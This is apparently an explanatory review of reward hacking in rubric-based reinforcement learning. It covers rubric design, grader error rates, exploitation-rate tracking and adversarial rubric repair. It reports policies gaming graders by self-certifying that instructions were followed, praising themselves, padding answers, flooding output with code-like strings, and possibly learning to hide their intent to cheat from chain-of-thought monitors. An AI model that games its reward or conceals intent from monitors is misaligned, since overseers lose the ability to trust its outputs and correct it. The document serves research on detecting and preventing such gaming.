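At the end of that run, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a clear majority, the panel chose the trained policy when given the rubric and the untrained model otherwise.

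The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues report these averages, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
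| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges, however, were prompted to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against long answers, and judges without it might have reported a smaller overall decline. In the science run with the strong grader, the trained and untrained models were closer to equal. The overall rating fell by only 0.31 points, although one of the judges, GPT-5.4, still preferred the untrained model.

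### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, about 26 per prompt, by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of all the weight went to specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1% or so fitted neither class. None of the weights were negative, so an answer earned points by meeting an absence criterion. A typical one was "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions".

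Over the run, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the score, out of 100, and the loss on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. If the policy had ended up failing every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, and its score would still have risen by about 9 points.

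The largest gain came on criteria for safety disclaimers, which the policy met 25.6% of the time before training and 60.4% after. Advising the reader to see a doctor requires no medical knowledge. The judges without rubrics found no comparable improvement in safety. The policy gained only 12.5 points on criteria for specific medical statements, which do require it to know medicine.

Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. To see how these changes relate, Mahmoud's group compared each prompt with itself across eight checkpoints. Pooling all prompts would have hidden the relation within each prompt, because hard prompts produce both low scores and many errors. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more of these criteria had almost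 no relation to the share of claims that were wrong. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, and the judges' correctness scale counts mistakes without considering the error rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational. Comparing each prompt with itself removes differences in difficulty, but length, claims and criteria met all rise during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the others. Each configuration also ran only once. A direct test would train two policies on the same prompts, with more of the weight on absence criteria for one of them. Mahmoud's group list this kind of reweighting as a next step.

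The HealthBench results don't test whether absence criteria make a rubric harder to game. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria, and the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues call the smaller effects consistent with the better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them, so the balance can't explain the smaller drop, which is more likely due to the difference in prompts.

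### Repairing the fever rubric

In the fever example, answer A covered the warning signs and fluids and scored 0.8. Answer B also explained how to take a temperature, and scored 1.0 despite giving a wrong dose. Suppose the developer adds a fourth criterion, "states a wrong dose of medicine", with a weight of −5. Under the formula that gives credit for avoided faults, the scores become

$$R_A = \frac{5+3+5}{15} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad R_B = \frac{5+3+2+0}{15} \approx 0.67$$

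In a rollout group of fifteen answers like A and one like B, B's advantage changes from about +3.9 to about −3.9, so training now makes B less likely.

The penalty for a fault has to be larger than the points an answer can gain from it. B gains 2 points over A for the temperature advice, so a penalty of 1 would leave B ahead and a penalty of 2 would produce a tie.

A policy can also avoid wrong doses by never mentioning a dose. If parents need a dose, the rubric should also reward a correct one, say with 3 points. With a 5-point penalty for a wrong dose, a policy that gives the right dose with probability $p$ gains on average by answering if $3p > 5(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.625$. A developer who wants the policy to give a dose only when it is at least 90% likely to be right would need a penalty of 27 points, nine times the reward. A rubric that gives merits and faults similar weights rewards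 a good deal of guessing.

The repaired rubric still catches only the mistake somebody thought of. An answer could give the right dose of one medicine and recommend aspirin as an alternative, which doctors avoid in feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. The answer would lose no points, because no criterion covers that mistake.

Errors are harder to list than merits because the number of possible errors has no natural limit. A doctor can list the six or seven things a good answer should contain, but the policy can get each of them wrong in many ways, and it can add false claims on subjects the doctor never considered. Mahmoud and colleagues make the same point about answers that are bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false.

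A general criterion such as "contains no medical errors" covers every error, but the grader has to judge every claim in the answer from its own knowledge, whereas for a presence criterion it only looks for one passage. The general criterion also counts only once, so errors after the first don't lower the score. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims is then free of errors 82% of the time, and one with 30 claims 55% of the time. If the criterion carries 3.6% of the weight, as criteria about correctness did in Mahmoud's rubrics, tripling the number of claims lowers the expected score by about 1 point out of 100. Meeting two or three more presence criteria could easily make up for that.

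Instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to make every criterion specific and checkable without a search, and ruled out "the response must be accurate" as too vague. Those rules make grading more reliable, but they also favour criteria of the form "the answer states X".

### What economists found about incomplete measures

Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

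In the simplest case there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what an extra unit of effort on each is worth to the employer, and let $s$ be the effort that the unmeasured task loses for each unit added to the measured one. If the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - s\,B_2$$

With $B_1 = 2$, $B_2 = 5$ and $s = 0.3$, the best rate is 0.5, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. At $s = 0.4$, the best rate is zero, so the employer should pay a flat wage.

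For a rubric, this suggests that if meeting a presence criterion crowds out something the rubric doesn't measure, the criterion should get less weight than its own value would justify. Lowering all the weights by the same factor has no effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Developers can instead weaken the incentive by lowering the criterion's weight relative to the others, training for fewer steps or penalizing drift more strongly. The analogy is loose because a teacher's hours are limited, so more test preparation has to displace something, whereas a policy may not face as strict a tradeoff. Longer answers are almost by definition less concise, but nobody has measured how much correctness a policy gives up for each extra point of completeness.

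Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) which kinds of effort a scoring rule can elicit. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among activities, and each activity raises the measured features at its own rate. The evaluator chooses how to combine the features into a score. If raising a feature never lowers the score, the evaluator can elicit a given division of effort only if no other mix of activities achieves feature values at least as high with less effort. When that condition holds, the evaluator can elicit it with a simple weighted sum of the features.

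Suppose a rubric scores research reports on topics covered and sources cited. An hour of real research adds one of each, an hour of padding adds three topics, and an hour of pasting in unread sources adds two citations. Twenty minutes of padding and thirty of pasting then score as much as an hour of research, however the two criteria are weighted. Research scores at least as well as padding only if a citation is worth at least twice as much as a topic, but it scores at least as well as pasting only if a citation is worth no more than a topic, so no weights satisfy both conditions. A criterion that only research improves, such as whether the cited sources support the claims, can fix this. If an hour of research adds one point on that criterion, and it has a weight of 2 against 1 for the others, an hour of research scores 4 points, padding 3 and pasting 2.

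The example shows why a developer should look for a missing criterion before adjusting the rubric's weights. This model of effort applies only roughly to training, because an AI doesn't work a limited number of hours. The closest equivalent to work that takes little effort is a habit that the AI already shows occasionally before training, since training can reinforce it early.

A later paper, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), adds features that causally affect one another and agents who only partly know the scoring rule. Similarly, a policy in rubric training learns from scores and doesn't normally see the criteria. The paper finds that even when agents know the full rule, it can be hard to compute one that elicits the desired effort.

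The same reasoning supports using rubrics where developers have so far relied on answer keys. A reward for the final answer to a mathematics problem measures a single feature, and a model that remembers the answer can earn it without solving the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types. In the most serious type, the "miracle step", the solution jumps to the right answer without a valid derivation. The researchers probed models for their answers directly and linked these jumps to recall, though they describe the link as correlational. They score the reasoning against a rubric, so the reward also depends on features that recall alone doesn't improve. They produced the rubrics with a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and manual filtering, and they can't fully separate the benefit of the rubric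 format from that of the model's knowledge.

### Criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones

A rubric written from the prompt alone usually covers the basics, and strong answers all meet them. Zhang and colleagues show why this is a problem for training. With a penalty on drift of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi_r$ reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the score $r$:

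$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If scores start out spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the original answers supplies 63% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half supplies less than 1%. Putting poor answers in the wrong order therefore does little harm as long as they stay at the bottom, but mistakes among the top answers do a lot of harm. The theory assumes that all answers of equal quality get the same score, so it doesn't cover tricks that raise the scores of only some poor answers.

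GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt, and a grader scores a pool of candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to reflect what distinguishes them. This cycle can repeat several times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the "good" candidates, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the "great" ones, and sixteen leading models of 2025 produced the diverse pool.

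Zhang and colleagues used the resulting rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better, with ties counted as wrong.

| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers |
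|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The win rates in finance rose in the same order, from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, policies trained on the unrevised rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the rubrics from diverse pairs also declined, but much later.

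GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang's group chose this to keep disagreements between two models out of the comparison, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, are better evidence. The diverse pairs produced the best policy but not the best agreement on strong answers, so accuracy on those answers can't be the whole explanation.

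The rubric format didn't help much by itself. An ordinary reward model, trained on GPT-4.1's choices between the policy's own answers, reached a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. It beat the unrevised rubrics, and only the rubrics from four pairs clearly beat it on both measures.

One revision concerned a girl with a probable blood clot in a vein behind the eye. Two answers had tied at 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric required an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned the scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The scan accounted for two points of the difference, and naming other nerves that the clot might affect accounted for the third.

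Both of those criteria reward including something. Only 6.6% of all revisions in the health domain introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones, as one would expect, because great answers contain fewer errors to learn from. A developer who compares only excellent answers will get a rubric that is better at distinguishing strengths but may be no better at catching faults. Comparing an excellent answer with the policy's own flawed ones would give the rubric writer more faults to work from.

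### Criteria against known tricks

Some tricks are common enough to forbid in every rubric. He, Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using rubrics written by a model trained on human-written ones (*AdvancedIF*, 2025). In early runs, Maverick began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader often accepted them as true. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required an answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other required a complete answer whose last sentence wasn't cut off.

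They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give no rates, only a comparison of sample answers to a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes. The policy trained without them followed most of the jokes with a note on which requirements the joke met, added a paragraph certifying the whole set, and then repeated the set in revised versions. He and colleagues had also trained their grader to resist such claims, so it isn't clear how much the two criteria would achieve alone.

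The researchers wrote the criteria in response to gaming they had already seen. A developer can copy them at the start of a new project, but they don't protect against tricks that nobody has recorded.

How the criteria combine into a score also affects how well such a prohibition works. If the score is a weighted average of ten criteria, breaking the prohibition lowers it by perhaps a tenth. He and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so breaking any prohibition removed the whole reward. On their own benchmark, a model trained this way met all the criteria on 58.1% of prompts, compared with 53.6% for one trained on the fraction of criteria met and 51.4% before training. The benchmark counts an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

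An all-or-nothing reward suits short rubrics that the policy often meets in full. Under the repaired fever rubric, answer A would score 0 for leaving out the temperature advice and answer B would score 0 for the wrong dose. A group of such answers would provide no training signal. Mahmoud's medical rubrics have about 26 criteria each, and the policy met fewer than half of them even after training, so this reward would almost always be 0.

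### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for new tricks before the policy finds them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *Rubric Dropout* group) use language models to alternately attack and repair each rubric. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new rubric keeps the valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

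In one of their examples, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only for Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds the missing fact to the rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested their rubrics on nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On average, the rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for their version of Zhang's method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write out bad answers. When the attacker only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.7%, and accuracy on two of the nine collections was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics, perhaps because repairs for imagined defects penalised good answers. When the attacker wrote answers without deliberate defects, average accuracy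 was 72.8%. In one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

They then trained three small Qwen models on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. Their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% using Zhang's method. Their method lost two comparisons, both for a 7-billion-parameter model, but won when the tests corrected for length or style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less gaming. Direct evidence would require tracking the training score and an independent measure of quality over a long training run.

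The method is limited in what it can catch because the main experiments used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model lacks the information that aspirin is dangerous for a feverish child, it is unlikely to plant the error in an attack or identify it as a defect. Using models from different companies, or a doctor as the quality judge, would help.

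The method also gives every criterion the same weight and accepts a repair as soon as the bad answer scores below full marks. For the fever rubric, it might add the criterion about wrong doses and stop. A, which lacks the temperature advice, and B, which gives the wrong dose, would then each meet three of the four criteria and score 0.75, so training would not favor the safe answer. A stricter test would accept a repair only if the bad answer scores below an ordinary answer that is incomplete but safe.

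## Choosing a grader and measuring its errors

A repaired rubric still needs a grader that applies it correctly. Before training begins, a developer can measure how often a grader gets criteria wrong. This costs little compared with the training run.

### Auditing the candidates

The audit starts with a sample of answers from the untrained policy. Each candidate grader and the reference panel mark every answer against its rubric, and the developer compares their marks criterion by criterion. A criterion is a false positive if the candidate credits it but most of the panel rejects it, and a false negative if the candidate rejects it but most of the panel credits it.

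Mahmoud and colleagues audited six OpenAI models and one from Alibaba's Qwen family as graders of answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives the medical results. The last column is an estimate of how many of each grader's credits were wrong. It assumes that the answers met 30% of the criteria, close to what the group later measured for the untrained model.

| Candidate grader | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives | Share of credits that are wrong (estimate) |
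|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 56% |

The two error columns are percentages of all judgments, which makes the errors look small. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of all judgments, which is nearly a third of the times it gave credit. Agreement can also mislead, because a grader that rejected every criterion would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

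Averages over all criteria also hide which errors affect training. GRPO compares answers only within a rollout group, so if a grader wrongly credits a criterion in every answer in the group, the error cancels. The audit should therefore include several answers per prompt and identify the criteria on which the grader's mistakes favour some answers over others.

A developer can also test a grader on cases whose correct marks are known in advance. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, altered correct sequences of actions in ways known to either preserve or break correctness, then checked whether its grader marked them correctly. For a rubric, the equivalent is to take an answer that meets a criterion and make two versions, one with the relevant passage deleted and one with it reworded but its meaning unchanged. The grader should reject the first and accept the second.

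### Why false positives grow during training

If a grader's errors were random, false positives would be no worse than false negatives. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of unmet criteria that the grader credits and $\rho^-$ the share of met criteria that it rejects. Meeting a criterion then raises its expected grade by

$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, points out that the false positive and false negative rates weaken the signal equally when answers are graded right or wrong. An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers added errors to rewards based on unit tests, using 25 combinations of the two rates. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the model's best test score was 0.878, compared with 0.896 when they swapped the rates. With 50% false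 positives and 15% false negatives, it was 0.886, compared with 0.860 when they swapped them. They conclude that these differences don't establish that avoiding one type of error is generally better than avoiding the other. All the results come from a single random seed.

Graders also make systematic errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that rewards from language models can be biased as well as noisy, and a policy can learn to exploit a bias. Suppose a criterion requires answers to explain how to take a child's temperature. At first, 10% of the policy's answers do so, another 10% only say "keep an eye on the temperature", and the grader credits both. False positives are then 10% of the judgments on this criterion. Training makes the other 80% of answers rarer. If the two credited kinds stay equally common, each eventually makes up half of all answers, and false positives rise to 50% of the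 judgments.

False negatives often shrink instead. Suppose 20% of answers explain the method, but the grader recognises only the half that use the word "thermometer". The policy learns to use the word, and the false negatives disappear with little harm to the answers. But if the grader consistently rejects a correct dose, the policy will learn to leave it out or change it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a grader's scores to test the effect on training. They added 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever the answer had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight runs, using each of the four biases once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions. In six runs the model learned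 to use the feature more and more, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model rewarded for self-praise on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without a planted bias and 42.8 before training.

The policy usually learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good answers. In the instruction-following run, where the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early on, they began to dominate at about step 116. In the health run, where they were rarer in successful answers, this happened at about step 460. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, and a bonus of 0.5 is large, but the result suggests that auditors should look closely at false positives in otherwise good answers. These errors are easy to overlook because the answers deserve high scores anyway.

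Whether a grader's errors are random or systematic affects the choice between two of the cheaper candidates. GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, and if errors are random it would give the stronger signal, at about 0.84 compared with 0.78. But it also made 50% more false positives, so GPT-OSS-20B is probably the safer choice if those errors are systematic. Mahmoud's group didn't train against either grader, so their runs can't show which is better.

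### The exploitation rate

An audit of the untrained policy can't show how the errors will grow. For that, Mahmoud and colleagues track the exploitation rate. They look at the criteria that the training grader credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, and calculate what share of their weight belongs to criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,n_t\,u_t}{\sum w\,n_t}$$

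The sums run over all criteria and test prompts. Here $w$ is the weight, $n_t$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $u_t$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it.

Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria between steps 100 and 125, with weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second and third. Two members reject the fourth. The exploitation rate is (4 + 2)/12, or 50%. A majority rule would also count the fourth criterion and give 58%. Criteria the grader had already wrongly credited at step 100 don't count.

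The level of the rate is hard to interpret. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so it can lose credit for a criterion and regain it by chance, and the regained credit counts as new. The rate can also rise because genuine gains become rarer while wrong credits continue at the same pace. A developer should therefore plot the total weight of the wrong credits next to the rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rate every 25 steps on 300 test prompts in each field. Without seeing the rubric, a judge also compared the final policy with the untrained model. The last column below shows how far overall quality fell on a 7-point scale.

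| Field | Training grader | Exploitation rate | Fall in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | 2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% | 1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend | 0.31 |

The 0.95 differs slightly from the panel's average of 1.02 for the same run, probably because it comes from GPT-5.4 alone. The stronger grader more than halved the fall in both fields, and the incomplete rubrics are the most likely reason for much of the remaining fall.

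The policy did improve at first under the weak grader. In the medical run, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. HealthBench scores, which came from GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and falling to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but calculated from their own scores, the loss is 19%. Under the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

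Using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem. The group repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored both higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud's group collected every wrong credit from the four runs, 53,447 in all. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training grader had failed. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then sorted the sentences into three kinds of error, which were almost equally common.

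In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, a criterion might require an answer to recommend fluids and describe the signs of dehydration, and the grader would accept an answer that only recommended fluids. Nearly all of these answers left out half of what the criterion required, and only a few gave too short a list.

In another 34.6%, the grader treated something implicit as if the answer had stated it. If a criterion requires a warning against aspirin, for example, the grader might accept an answer that recommends paracetamol because this implicitly rules out aspirin, but a parent who has aspirin at home still hasn't been warned. In nearly half of these cases, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason or qualification that the criterion also required.

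The remaining 29.4% came from imprecise matching. For example, a criterion might require the advice that a baby under three months with a fever should see a doctor the same day. The grader might accept "young children with a fever sometimes need medical attention", which is on the same topic but doesn't tell the parent what to do.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. They may be right, but OpenAI made both graders and the two models that described and sorted the errors. The prompt also told GPT-5.4 to name a structural requirement that the grader had failed to enforce, which would tend to make the errors look alike.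 Repeating the analysis with graders and classifiers from other companies would be a better test.

Rubric writers can still use these categories. A compound criterion is easier to check when each part is a separate question. But splitting it into two criteria gives points for half an answer, which is a problem if one half is useless or dangerous without the other, such as a dose without the daily maximum. Instead, the grader can answer the two questions separately, and a program can award the points only if both answers are yes.

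A criterion can discourage the grader from making inferences by requiring the answer to state something explicitly, and the grader can be required to quote the passage that does so. A program can then check that the quotation occurs in the answer. Writing the near miss into the criterion helps reduce imprecise matching, as in "general advice to seek medical attention does not count".

Criteria that contain lists also need careful wording. The group's grading instructions let an answer satisfy a criterion containing "such as" or "including" by giving just one of the examples, so a rubric writer who wants every item has to say so. The same instructions told graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, but the graders still made thousands of compound errors. Changing the criteria may work better than repeating the instruction, though the group didn't test this.

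### Cost and the limits of the panel

Developers use weak graders partly because strong ones cost more. The medical run had 12,519 prompts, with sixteen answers to each and five passes through the data, so the training grader had to grade about a million answers. The panel grades far fewer. Auditing 1,000 answers takes 3,000 panel calls, and checking 300 prompts at 19 checkpoints takes about 17,000, which is under 2% of the training grader's calls, although each panel call costs more.

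Stopping training early is another way to save money. At step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader had gained 0.078 on HealthBench, about three quarters of the best gain under the strong grader. But the weak grader's score never showed when to stop. To find that point, Mahmoud and colleagues had to use the panel or a measure based on the policy's own probabilities.

The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud's group compared its labels with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which calculates one score for passes and one for fails, each balancing missed cases against false alarms, and then averages the two. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini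 scored 76.3 and 74.5.

These results support the ranking of the two training graders but make the strong grader's exploitation rate less certain. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the experts might well side with GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a wrong credit counts only if all three panel members reject it. Requiring unanimity protects against one overly strict judge, but not against an error that all three share. Such errors are plausible because each member agreed with the other two on 95–97% of criteria. The expert labels also covered different rubrics, and the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, which had not been trained to score well with these graders.

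Errors that the judges share can also hide gaming. If a policy learns to state a falsehood that all three judges accept, the exploitation rate doesn't count it. Experts could label a sample of the policy's newly credited criteria, including some that the whole panel accepted, to catch both credit the panel wrongly accepted and credit it wrongly rejected.

The group trained each configuration only once. Its confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, so a second run with GPT-4o-mini might peak at step 150 or 300. The climb itself is unlikely to be due to chance, because the rate rose in both fields and at all three model sizes.

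### What the grader should see

A grader needs the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and it can mark all the criteria in one call. When Mahmoud's group had graders mark each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. With 26 criteria per prompt, marking them separately takes 26 times as many calls.

Many models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Showing this reasoning to a weak grader often makes it worse at spotting mistakes. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models such as Qwen3-8B passed more answers once they saw the reasoning, including on a sample balanced between right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, some passed nearly every answer. The researchers suggest that reasoning can stay coherent after an early error.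 One model began by placing the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album, then built a plausible account on that mistake.

OpenAI has a different reason for hiding a model's chain of thought from graders. In September 2026 it published guidelines for building safety cases, which are structured arguments that training a model is acceptably safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought in reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. It also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If a grader lowers the score for such an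 admission, the model can learn to stop writing it down while still cheating.

A developer who cares about the reasoning, as in a mathematical proof, can ask for it in the answer and grade it there. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't fully shield it from training, because GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

The answer itself can also confuse a grader. *Gaia2* reports that an agent trained with its grader learned to fill its output with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading, and it passed answers it should have failed. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped this.

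## Detecting gaming while training runs

The training score can't show whether the policy has started gaming the grader, because it rises just as much for a trick the grader credits as for a real improvement. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, but in the two runs with a weak grader, the reference panel's score peaked around the middle of training. Stopping rules from theory don't solve this, because they also need an outside estimate of how good the proxy is.

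### Comparing the training grader with a reference grader

Suppose two graders score the same answers under the same rubric. Each grader's average score at checkpoint $t$ is the average intended quality $Q_t$ plus that grader's average error:

$$R_t = Q_t + a_t \qquad\qquad P_t = Q_t + b_t$$

$R_t$ is the training grader's score and $P_t$ is the reference grader's. Subtracting $P_t$ from $R_t$ cancels out quality and leaves $a_t - b_t$. The gap at a single checkpoint therefore shows only that one grader is more lenient than the other. If the gap stays at 0.10 throughout training, the training grader is probably biased, but there is no sign that the policy is learning to exploit the bias.

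Changes between checkpoints are more informative than the scores at a single checkpoint. Suppose the training score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while the reference score falls from 0.50 to 0.46. At least one grader's error must have changed. If the reference grader's error stayed the same, quality fell by 0.04 and the training grader's error grew by 0.14. So researchers treat curves that move in opposite directions, like those in the *Rubric Dropout* runs, as a sign of gaming. If both scores rise but the gap widens, some of the training gain does not reflect better quality, although quality may still be improving.

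This reasoning fails if the reference grader's error also changes as the policy's answers change. Suppose the reference grader penalizes length, and its scores have become 0.06 too low as the answers have grown longer. Then the same numbers mean that quality rose by 0.02. Conversely, if both graders come to overrate the answers by the same amount, the gap stays constant while quality falls. This is likely when the shared rubric omits something, such as the wrong dose in the fever example.

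Some evidence suggests that outside judges can miss gaming. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy for praising itself on instruction-following tasks, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, while a policy trained without the reward for self-praise scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the gaming happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so the contrast is only suggestive.

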